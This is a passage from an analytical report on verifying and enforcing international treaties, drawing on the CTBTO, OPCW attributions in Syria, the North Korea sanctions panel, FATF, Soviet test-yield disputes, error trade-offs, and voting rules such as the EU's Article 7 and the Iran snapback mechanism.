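| Chemical weapons investigators | Samples, interviews and material from governments | Who carried out an attack in Syria | The treaty's political bodies and the UN |
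| Financial Action Task Force | Reviews by experts from other countries | Whether a country's scores are poor enough for referral | Its member governments |
| UN sanctions panels | Governments, open sources and their own inquiries | Who broke the sanctions | The Security Council |

### Measuring without judging

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Its organization, the CTBTO, nevertheless runs 307 monitoring facilities that pick up tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. The network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to a 6 February statement (CTBTO, 2026).

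The protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO, 2023) requires the International Data Centre to screen each event against standard criteria and report the result as a number. The criteria filter out events that look like earthquakes or ordinary blasting, but the parties make the "final judgements" about the nature of any event. All parties have equal access to the data, and any party can request a free expert analysis, which the others may also see.

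A body that accuses nobody is hard to call biased, but governments can still use its measurements politically. In February 2026 the United States accused China of testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, replied on 6 February that its monitoring network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test. Within a week, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that its ambassador in Vienna had cited this reply against the accusation. On 17 February a US official put the event's magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The same day, CTBTO (2026) confirmed in a second statement that there had been two very small tremors 12 seconds apart, but said they were far too weak to assess their cause with confidence.

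Floyd's two statements are compatible, but the first sounded like an acquittal and the second left the question open. An on-site inspection might have settled it, but the treaty allows one only after it enters into force. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, adds that the alleged test is even harder to verify now that years have passed.

An automatic penalty would need someone to turn such measurements into a finding of a breach. The test-ban treaty's drafters could have set a score above which an event counts as a test, but they left governments to decide whether one had taken place.

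### Who used chemical weapons in Syria?

For much of the Syrian war, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could report that someone had used chemical weapons but not who (UN News, *Global chemical weapons watchdog adds new powers to assign blame, following attacks*, 2018). In August 2015 the Security Council, including Syria's ally Russia, voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW. The inquiry could name perpetrators, but the Council had to renew its mandate every year.

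The inquiry into gas attacks in Syria blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the militant group Islamic State for two others. Its report on a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun was due on 26 October 2017. Russia wanted to discuss the report before voting on the inquiry's renewal, and vetoed the renewal on 24 October, according to Gulf Times' *Russia vetoes inquiry over Syria gas attacks*.

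The report blamed Syria. On 17 November, Japan proposed extending the inquiry for 30 days while the Council discussed how to improve it. Twelve of the 15 members voted in favour, but Russia used its veto again and the mandate ran out that night. Russia's ambassador said he could accept an extension only if the inquiry's "fundamental flaws" were corrected, according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017). The inquiry may well have had flaws, but Russia had supported it for two years. Waiting to see a report before renewing the investigators' mandate makes the renewal depend on what they find.

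The states that wanted to continue took the matter to a vote of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the parties approved a British proposal for the OPCW's own staff to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. The vote was 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Russia's UN ambassador had argued beforehand that only the Security Council could legitimately create a body to identify perpetrators, the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* reports. The decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), relies instead on the parties' power under the convention to review compliance.

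The 2018 decision has no expiry date, which protects the investigators more than anything else in it. One veto was enough to end the earlier inquiry because the Council had to vote to keep it, but the new team continues unless the parties vote to stop it. Creating the team required a two-thirds majority. If ending it requires the same majority and 106 states vote again, its opponents will need 71 votes, compared with the 24 they had in 2018.

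The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019 and has published five reports. Four of them attribute a total of six attacks to Syrian government forces, by the count of SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. The other attributes a 2015 attack at Marea to Islamic State.

The fifth report, OPCW (2026), concerns a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples. Like UN commissions of inquiry, it used a standard of proof of "reasonable grounds" to believe something based on sufficient and reliable information. It concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder, injuring 35 people whom the team could name and dozens more.

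The team cannot, however, compel anyone to hand over evidence, and it cannot declare a state in noncompliance with the convention. The OPCW's political bodies make that decision, so a penalty triggered by a formal finding of noncompliance would still require a vote by governments.

### How the North Korea panel ended

From 2009, a panel of eight experts monitored the UN sanctions on North Korea. The Secretary-General appointed them in consultation with the Security Council's sanctions committee, according to PISM's *Sanctions Regime on North Korea Weakens Further*. For 14 years the Council renewed the panel's mandate unanimously. Russia vetoed the next renewal on 28 March 2024, with 13 members voting in favour and China abstaining, and the panel closed at the end of April.

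Russia's representative said that the panel spread biased information and relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. The American representative said that Russia vetoed the renewal because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". According to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, the panel's supporters had already offered to keep its midterm report confidential and to link the renewal to wider talks on the sanctions. Russia had wanted all the sanctions to expire after a year unless the Council renewed them. That demand went well beyond the panel's methods, so better evidence would probably not have prevented the veto.

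The need for renewal had weakened the panel long before the veto. According to RUSI's *Russia Just Gutted the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*, Russia and China had threatened to withhold renewal unless the sanctions committee changed the panel's mandate. Most of the changes were minor, but together they reduced the panel's autonomy.

In October 2024, the United States and ten of its allies and partners, including South Korea, Japan and Britain, set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). No veto can end it, but it has no mandate from the Council. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that some Council members seem to think it lacks the authority of a UN body. North Korea calls it a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*).

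MSMT's third report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 workers abroad, mostly in China and Russia. The team notified 35 countries in advance and printed the replies that contained substantive new information. But the team's facts come from its member governments and open sources, and outsiders cannot check what the governments supplied in confidence.

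The UN sanctions committee still exists, but in August 2026 it had no chair because Council members could not agree on the year's appointments. The WTO's Appellate Body also still exists but lacks the members it needs because appointments were blocked.

### Letting scores choose the cases

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, uses numerical thresholds to decide which countries to examine more closely. Experts from other countries rate each country's laws and how well they work. In the round of reviews before the 2024 reforms, a country qualified for referral if, for example, it complied only partly or not at all with 20 or more of FATF's 40 recommendations.

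A country's scores only partly determine whether it comes under active review. Under the criteria FATF (2024) announced for the next round, a country whose scores are poor enough for referral gets priority if it is a FATF member, if the World Bank classes it as high-income and it has more than two banks, or if its financial sector holds more than $10 billion. Countries that the UN classes as least developed get priority only if FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk, and they may then have two years to improve.

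Suppose two countries have equally bad scores and neither is rich or a FATF member. One has a financial sector of $12 billion and gets priority for review, while the other, with $8 billion, does not. If the first is also a least developed country, FATF members have to judge its risk before the review can begin.

Members also decide what happens afterwards. They meet three times a year to choose which countries to put on the "grey list" for increased monitoring or the "black list" for high risk, according to the People's Bank of China's *High-Risk Jurisdictions and Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring Published by FATF (October 2024)*. The scores make it harder to leave an ally off the agenda, but members can still spare it later. Members also discuss and adopt the reports that contain the scores, so a country with exactly 20 poor ratings has a strong reason to lobby: it could escape that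 test by getting one of them raised.

Choosing the criteria is political too. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025), which works against financial crime, noted that more than half of the countries on FATF's grey list were in sub-Saharan Africa. Critics thought this was unfair to poor countries whose banks matter little to world finance. FATF expects its new criteria to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the next round. But governments made that change for every country at once, in a published rule, and such a rule is harder to bend for an ally than a decision about one case.

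### Are the experts political too?

Russia's complaints about the two UN inquiries have a reasonable basis. Governments choose the experts or the people who appoint them. They also pay for the work, as the parties to the test-ban treaty do by covering its organization's costs every year. And they supply much of the intelligence, as the United States did when it gave the IAEA its evidence on Syria's reactor. Honest, careful experts could still reach the conclusions that the governments supplying the intelligence wanted, because they never saw the rest of the evidence.

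Mixed teams can partly keep politics out of a finding. The OPCW's investigators for the Kafr Zeita report came from all five of the organization's regional groups, so a biased member would have had to persuade colleagues from countries with different interests. The MSMT lacks this check because its members broadly agree about North Korea.

Using several independent sources helps more. The Kafr Zeita team consulted laboratories, a forensic institute and outside specialists of different nationalities, none of whom had worked on the incident before. It compared their results with satellite images, videos and testimony, and used chemical tests to check whether someone could have staged the scene. A single government could plant a false document in such a file, but it would have trouble faking physical evidence to match, such as the corrosion inside a gas cylinder.

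Published methods let critics check the work. The CTBTO allows the most checking, because a government that distrusts its analysis can run its own on the same data. The OPCW describes its methods in detail but withholds some names and passages, partly to protect witnesses.

The fall of Bashar al-Assad's government later allowed an unusual test of the OPCW's findings. In 2018 the parties had inferred from the attacks that Syria was hiding chemical weapons. After President Assad fled the country in December 2024, the new authorities gave the team full access for the first time. In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from Assad's undeclared stocks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The bombs confirm that Syria had hidden stocks, but they are weaker evidence of who carried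 out each attack, and the new government had its own reasons to help blame the old one. Still, the team had considered the positions of Assad's government throughout and found no concrete information to support them.

The objection is stronger when applied to who gets investigated. The team's standing mandate covers only Syria. Elsewhere, the 2018 decision lets the OPCW help identify attackers only if the state where the attack took place asks, and a government that had gassed its own people would not ask. The North Korea panel likewise monitored sanctions on a single country. Neutral experts cannot correct for this, because governments set their mandates. Routine monitoring of every party, such as the CTBTO's, largely avoids the problem.

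### Findings without an automatic response

Chlorine killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. After the OPCW team reported on the attack, the organization's head, Fernando Arias, said the world now knew the facts. He added, "It is up to the international community to take action," according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

After the team's first report, the OPCW's Executive Council voted to condemn Syria's use of chemical weapons (reported by HSToday). In April 2021, after the second report, the parties suspended Syria's voting rights in the organization. The Security Council, where Russia could use its veto to protect Syria, imposed no sanctions for the attacks.

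An independent finding can still be useful when the main political body is blocked. The OPCW passes its evidence to a UN mechanism that prepares criminal cases, so courts may use it long after a government has lost the power to shield suspects from prosecution. States can also respond on their own. In October 2026, 11 countries and the EU cited the MSMT's findings in a joint statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). Those governments might have imposed the sanctions anyway, but the public findings gave them a common set of facts to cite.

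A finding also makes it more obvious when a government is protecting an ally. While the facts are in doubt, the government can protect the ally by calling for more study. Once investigators have named the ally, the government has to attack their work or block the response openly, as Russia did in 2017 when 12 Council members voted the other way. Russia was willing to do this, but a state with less at stake might not be.

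Much of this value depends on speed. The OPCW's first report came three years after the attacks it described, and its report on Douma took almost five. The Kafr Zeita report came out more than nine years after the attack and 13 months after Assad lost power, which was far too late to deter him, though it may still help a prosecutor.

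## What if the verifiers are wrong?

Inspectors who answer to no government can still misread an instrument or mix up samples. As a result, they can report a breach by a party that complied (a false positive) or miss a real breach. A political body deciding how to respond can discount evidence it doubts. An automatic trigger turns a false positive straight into a penalty, so its drafters have to decide beforehand how many false positives and missed breaches they will accept.

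### Trading one error for the other

Suppose inspectors estimate each party's production under the invented chemical treaty, which has a limit of 1,000 tonnes. Their estimates are right on average but follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 tonnes, so about two-thirds fall within 50 tonnes of the true figure. The treaty must specify how high an estimate must be to trigger a penalty.

| Penalty begins at | Chance of penalising a party that made 1,000 tonnes | Chance of missing a party that made 1,200 tonnes |
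|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | 50% | Under 0.01% |
| 1,050 tonnes | 16% | 0.1% |
| 1,100 tonnes | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1,150 tonnes | 0.1% | 16% |

Moving the threshold makes one error less likely but the other more likely. Reducing both requires more precise measurement. If the standard deviation fell to 25 tonnes, a threshold of 1,100 tonnes would reduce the probability of each error to about one in 30,000.

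### One breach among 300 sites

When breaches are rare, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a treaty covers 300 sites and one of them is in breach. The inspectors' test catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites. It will flag about three of the 299 compliant sites and probably the one in breach, so only about 24% of its flags are correct.

The inspectors could run a second, independent test on every flagged site and act only if both tests flag it. An innocent site would then have a one in 10,000 chance of being flagged twice, and about 97% of double flags would be correct. But the guilty site also has to be flagged twice, so the inspectors would miss almost 10% of breaches instead of 5%. A more sensitive first test could recover some of this loss. If it caught 99% of breaches and wrongly flagged 5% of compliant sites, the inspectors would recheck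 about 16 sites instead of four. The two tests together would catch 94% of breaches, and 86% of double flags would be correct.

These figures assume that the tests fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose half of the first test's false alarms come from a flaw the second test shares, such as a faulty reference sample. The second test would then confirm about 1.5 of the three false alarms, and a double flag would be right only 37% of the time. Repeating a flawed test does not help either, because the flaw causes a systematic error. The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes systematic error, which stays the same when inspectors repeat a measurement, from random error, which shrinks. A second test is most useful when it relies on a different kind of evidence.

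The IAEA publishes targets for both errors, missed detections and false alarms. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), an advisory group proposed the first figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA set the chance of detecting missing nuclear material at 90% for its "high" level of checking and 20% for its "low" level, with false alarms usually at 5% or less. The current edition adds a middle level of 50% and gives 1% as a typical false alarm rate.

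A high chance of detection requires many measurements. Suppose a store holds 300 cans, each containing a kilogram of plutonium, and a state has secretly emptied eight. By the agency's formula, inspectors must measure 9 cans for a 20% chance of finding an empty one, 25 cans for 50% and 76 cans for 90%. A 20% chance deters only if the penalty is large. To be deterred, the violator in the earlier example, which gained 5 from a breach, would have to expect a penalty above 25.

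At a false alarm rate of 1%, the agency would get about three false alarms from every 300 tests even if no state had taken anything. It can tolerate them because an alarm leads to an investigation, not a penalty.

### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, largely because of a systematic error. The treaty, signed by President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in July 1974, prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon at first proposed 100, but the defence secretary insisted on 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits, so the choice probably had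 more to do with the American weapons programme than with verification. Both countries said they observed the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990.

American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from P waves, usually the first seismic waves to arrive from an explosion. They converted the strength of the waves into kilotons with a formula based on American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The hot rock deep under Nevada weakens these waves more than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan does, so the same explosion looks larger in Kazakhstan. American scientists had known of the problem since the mid-1960s. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, they got 300 kilotons.

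Analysts described their estimates as uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a test of exactly 150 kilotons would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Part of this uncertainty was random, and part came from not knowing how much to correct for the geology.

From April 1976 the US Air Force reported Soviet tests well above the limit, and the Carter administration protested in private. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that the formula needed a correction, but they recommended only about half of what the data suggested because they wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. This made a missed breach less likely but a false positive more likely. From 1981 until 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

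Some critics of the treaty thought even this correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adopted the correction to avoid challenging the Soviet Union, and that within a year Soviet tests again seemed to be about twice the limit.

The technical evidence mostly went against the accusers. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that analysts had overestimated the yields of Soviet tests and made incorrect claims of cheating because they had not properly accounted for the geology. With the best available correction, a few tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but van der Vink and Paine report that all of them were within the scatter expected from lawful tests. Some high estimates were inevitable. If a country held 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, and the only error was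 random scatter by a factor of two, about half of the estimates would exceed the limit, and there would be a 40% chance that at least one exceeded 300 kilotons.

Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of producing so low an estimate. In June 1988 the head of the arms control agency treated a lack of proof that the Soviet Union had complied as evidence of violations. He called violations likely on the grounds that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

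The treaty's original protocol required each side, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area, so that analysts could check their formulas and reduce the error. But the United States did not ratify the treaty, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The exchange did not take place until June 1988.

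That year Soviet scientists visited Nevada to watch the United States measure one of its own tests with an on-site method that the Reagan administration preferred to seismology. The method reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, but American officials said the test had complied, and the Soviet seismic estimate of 140 kilotons supported them. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

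Van der Vink and Paine, who were sympathetic to a complete test ban, believe that officials who opposed one exaggerated the uncertainty to delay it. The officials' motive is harder to prove than the error in the estimates. If the treaty had imposed a penalty whenever an American estimate exceeded 150 kilotons, it would have punished the Soviet Union repeatedly for tests that were probably lawful. The same rule would have punished the United States for its own test in 1988.

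### Punishing when nobody cheated

Ignoring all doubtful evidence would not solve the problem, because a party could then cheat wherever the evidence was likely to be doubtful. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses the same difficulty in cartels, groups of firms that limit their output to keep prices high. A firm in the model sees the market price but not how much its rivals sell, so when the price falls, it cannot tell whether a rival cheated or customers bought less. The firms therefore follow a rule that when the price drops below a set level, they all sell more for a fixed period, which lowers everyone's profits, and then return to their limits.

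No firm in the model cheats, because it would lose more from the price war than it gained by cheating. Every price war therefore starts with a fall in demand, and the firms know this. They still have to fight the price war, because if they excused every fall in price, a firm could cheat without being punished.

A treaty can work in the same way. Suppose that a party gains 5 from a breach, and that the chance of a finding against it is 60% if it breaches and 10% if it complies. Breaching raises the chance of a penalty by 50 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 10 to deter it. With a penalty of 10, a compliant party loses an average of 1 a year through false positives. With a penalty of 30 it loses 3, even though a penalty just above 10 would deter a breach. Penalties should therefore be short and limited when innocent parties will sometimes be penalized. Better verification reduces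 the burden on compliant parties further. With the error rates of the single test in the 300-site example, a penalty of about 5.3 would be enough, and a compliant party would lose only 0.05 a year on average.

Later theory complicates this advice. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), a blog post, quotes the economist David Pearce explaining that punishing mildly after a wider range of signals is generally less efficient, because the weaker signals are worse at telling good behaviour from bad. Suppose the treaty acted only on very strong evidence, which turned up against 20% of violators and 1% of compliant parties. The penalty would have to be about 26, but a compliant party would lose only 0.26 a year on average, a quarter of what it lost under the milder rule.

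Rare, harsh penalties are harder to use between governments. A state that wrongly suffered a loss of 26 might leave the treaty, and its trading partners might refuse to impose a penalty that would also hurt them. It seems safer to use light penalties when the evidence is weak and heavy ones only when it is strong.

A treaty also needs a rule for when a penalty ends. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested the Green and Porter model in a laboratory and found that participants' behaviour fitted permanent price wars better than the temporary ones in the model. The participants were not governments, but the result suggests that parties may not return to cooperation unless the treaty sets a date in advance.

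### Rules that allow for mistakes

The simplest protection is a margin between the legal limit and the point where penalties begin. Because designers cannot predict a weapon's exact yield, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came with an understanding, nicknamed the "whoops" clause, that allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

A treaty can also use a two-stage trigger, in which a first warning prompts a closer look and only a confirmed finding brings a penalty. The IAEA sorts warnings similarly. Its 2001 glossary classed a discrepancy in a plant's records as a possible "anomaly" once it involved a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for a bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). The first stage can safely be automatic, because a mistake would subject an innocent party to little more than an extra inspection.

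For AI agreements, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings.

| Response | What happens | What an innocent party could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The verifier asks for an explanation | Staff time |
| Focused investigation | The verifier checks the suspect site or activity more intensively | Time and money |
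| More intrusive checks | More people examine the party's records and, as a last resort, its code | Trade or state secrets |
| Precautionary pause | The party shuts down some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation | Computing time, possibly at great expense |
| Partial penalty | The other parties impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability | Part of the penalty |

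The early steps are the easiest to reverse. Inspectors can leave, but a developer cannot make its code secret again once an outsider has read it. A pause ends when the machines restart, though the lost time could matter a great deal in a close race. A pause also stops violations only on clusters that the party has declared. Baker and colleagues include partial penalties to deter a state from splitting one large violation into many small, ambiguous ones.

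They present these steps as options, so the verifier would still have discretion. A treaty could make the ladder more automatic by tying each step to a level of evidence. For example, one unexplained reading could require an explanation within ten days, and two independent signs of a breach could start a focused investigation. The six main sources of evidence that Baker and colleagues describe would suit such a rule because they are largely independent. A whistleblower's testimony does not depend on whether someone calibrated a power meter correctly.

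The accused party also needs a quick hearing. Zambia escaped a mistaken finding under the Montreal Protocol by showing that it had counted some refrigerants twice. The hearing should have a firm deadline, after which the response takes effect. Without a deadline, the accused could delay indefinitely, as WTO members can by appealing to a body that has no judges.

The other parties could compensate a state that was wrongly penalized. Suppose each penalty costs its target 100. If 97% of findings are right, as in the two-test example, compensation would cost the other parties about 3 per penalty on average. If only 24% are right, it would cost them about 76. Compensation would give them a reason to insist on good evidence before imposing a penalty, though it might also make them reluctant to admit a mistake afterwards.

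### Cheating inside the margin

Parties that know the margin may exploit it. If penalties in the chemical treaty begin at an estimate of 1,100 tonnes, a party that makes 1,050 tonnes has only a 16% chance of a penalty each year. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. The IAEA describes a concealment method called "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), in which a state removes nuclear material and hopes the loss will pass for measurement error.

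The same percentage error can conceal a larger diversion at a larger plant. Cochran, a critic of the agency's targets, looked at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. The recorded and measured stocks at these plants typically differ by 0.5% to 1% of throughput. In a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that difference amounts to between half and all of a significant quantity of plutonium. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and Cochran estimates that a state could divert a significant quantity from one of them in about a month without detection.

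But random error can also work against a cheat. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 200-kiloton test might look like 250 kilotons instead of 150. In the chemical treaty, a party that made 1,050 tonnes every year would have a 58% chance of at least one penalty within five years. Inspectors can do better by combining measurements from several years. A suitable threshold for the ten-year average would catch this party 88% of the time, while wrongly penalising a party exactly at the limit only 2.3% of the time. The IAEA likewise tracks the cumulative total of unaccounted-for material. But averaging cannot remove a systematic error like the one in the Nevada formula.

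The danger of a margin depends on what a party can gain within it. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty because they expected to detect sustained testing above the limit and thought a single undetected test would bring little military advantage. A single undetected theft of plutonium, by contrast, could supply a bomb. Drafters can reduce the danger by setting the legal limit well below the level they fear, so that a party that uses the whole margin still does little harm. But a lower limit also forbids some harmless activity.

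## Can voting rules stop a state or its allies from blocking action?

An accurate finding may bring no response if the accused state and its allies sit on the body that must approve the response. Drafters can take away the accused state's vote. They can also make the penalty the default, so that the state's allies have to win a vote to stop it.

### Taking away the accused state's vote

The UN Charter only partly prevents Security Council members from judging their own case. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute, even a permanent member, to abstain from voting on decisions about peaceful settlement, which fall mainly under Chapter VI. The rule does not cover Chapter VII, under which the Council imposes sanctions and authorises force, so a permanent member can lawfully veto penalties against itself.

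States have seldom followed the rule, even for decisions it covers. A few abstained in the Council's early years, but the last clear case usually cited is from 1960, when Argentina, then an elected member, did not vote on its complaint that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. A government that wants to vote can call the matter a "situation" instead of a "dispute", and the Council often does not specify which chapter it is using. On 25 February 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring the invasion. Norway's representative said that in the spirit of the Charter Russia should have abstained, but the veto still counted.

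The European Union (EU) applies exclusion more consistently. Under Article 126 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, finance ministers disregard a country's vote when they decide whether it has an excessive budget deficit and what it must do. A decision needs a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of the remaining states with at least 65% of their population. Large allies can still protect a country. For example, Germany, Italy and one other euro country could together block a measure against France. The EU has since reversed the voting on some deficit penalties, so that they take effect unless a qualified majority rejects them.

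### How Poland and Hungary protected each other

Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, an accused state has no vote at any stage, but a single ally can still block the suspension of its voting rights. The article allows suspension for a serious and persistent breach of the EU's basic values, which include democracy and the rule of law. Ministers can first warn of a clear risk of such a breach if four-fifths of the other members agree, which today means 21 of 26. National leaders can declare that a breach exists only if all the other members agree. Ministers can then suspend the state's rights by qualified majority.

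The European Commission opened a case against Poland in December 2017, mainly over laws that gave politicians more control of the courts. The European Parliament opened one against Hungary in September 2018 over issues including the courts, press freedom and corruption. Each government was excluded from voting in its own case but could vote in the other's. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, said he would veto sanctions against Poland, and the Polish government promised Hungary the same. One veto was enough to block a suspension. Ministers held hearings for years but did not even vote on whether there was a clear risk.

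The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele suggested in 2016 that the EU should act against both countries together, so that neither could vote. But the treaty excludes only "the Member State in question" from voting, and it was never clear that this phrase could cover two states. The plan would also have helped only as long as no third government joined them.

Hungary lost its protector when Poland elected a new government in October 2023, but in January 2024 Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would never agree to punish Hungary. The Commission closed the Polish case that May, after Poland's new ministers set out a plan to restore the courts' independence. Article 7 had failed to restrain both the old Polish government and Orbán's before voters replaced them. Hungary's case was more than seven years old and still at its first stage when Orbán lost the April 2026 election.

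The EU had more success when it threatened to withhold money and no longer required unanimity. A 2020 regulation lets ministers withhold EU funds by qualified majority if breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget. In December 2022 they froze about €6.3 billion meant for Hungary. The regulation let Hungary vote on its own penalty, but the penalty still passed, whereas Hungary had escaped sanctions under Article 7 even though it had no vote in its own case there. Hungary did have some bargaining power. The Commission had proposed freezing €7.5 billion, and governments settled on the lower figure as part of a wider deal in which Hungary lifted its vetoes on aid to Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax.

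### An accused state with six allies

Suppose a council of 15 governments decides on penalties under the invented chemical treaty. The accused state and six of its allies sit on the council, the other eight members want a penalty, and every member allowed to vote does so.

| Rule | Result with six allies | Allies needed to escape if the accused votes | Allies needed if it is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
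| Consensus | No penalty | 0 | 1 |
| Two-thirds must approve | No penalty (8 votes, 10 needed) | 5 | 5 |
| A simple majority must approve | Penalty | 7 | 7 |
| Penalty stands unless ten members oppose it | Penalty | 9 | 10 |

If a state accused of a violation has six allies in a 15-member body, and the other eight members support a penalty, the voting rule decides the outcome. Under consensus, any ally can block the penalty, even if the accused has no vote. The penalty also fails if two-thirds of the other 14 members must approve it, because it needs ten votes and gets eight. Eight votes are enough if the rule is a simple majority of the 14. The penalty also stands if blocking it takes ten votes, because the allies have only six, or seven with the accused.

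Excluding the accused from the vote changes none of these results, and it never means the accused needs more than one extra ally. Reversing the default has a much larger effect. Under the two-thirds rule, the accused needs only five allies to escape a penalty. If the same ten votes are needed to stop the penalty instead of to approve it, the accused needs nine. Lowering the threshold for approval to a simple majority also makes a penalty harder to block, but the effect is smaller.

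Reversing the default therefore matters more than excluding the accused state. Exclusion is most useful against a state that has no allies on the body but could block a decision alone, by withholding consensus or using a veto. Exclusion also makes the decision look fairer, which is a good reason to keep a rule like the Montreal Protocol's. Under that rule, committee members take no part in recommendations on their own cases.

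A reversed default can also help a minority impose its will. If it takes ten of fifteen votes to stop a penalty, six members can keep it in force against the wishes of the other nine. It therefore matters who can start the process and what evidence they need. Under the WTO's reverse consensus, a single government can insist on retaliation, but only after independent judges have ruled in its favour. The UN's snapback procedure for Iran did not require an independent ruling.

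### How snapback reversed the veto

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in Resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). The resolution provided for the end of six earlier resolutions on Iran. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions if Iran then broke the deal, so the drafters made the return of the old sanctions the default.

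Paragraph 11 of the resolution let any participant that believed there was "significant non-performance" of the deal notify the Council. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Under paragraph 12, if the Council did not adopt that resolution in time, the old sanctions would apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

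A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto. Under snapback, these requirements worked against Iran, because sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any one of France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto that resolution. Sedehi calls this a reverse veto in *UN Sanctions on Iran*. Russia and China kept their vetoes, but there was no resolution imposing sanctions for them to block. The Council also did not have to agree on a penalty, because its earlier resolutions already specified the sanctions.

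Russia and China voted for this arrangement in 2015, although it weakened their power to protect Iran. They gave up less than they would have under a general rule, because snapback applied to one country, restored only sanctions they had already approved, and was due to lapse on 18 October 2025. Ten years after the vote, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called it a "trap" for Iran, CBS News reported.

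### The American attempt in 2020

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. In August 2020 the United States asked the Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire, and only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Six days later the United States notified the Council under paragraph 11, arguing that it could still use snapback because Resolution 2231 named it as a participant.

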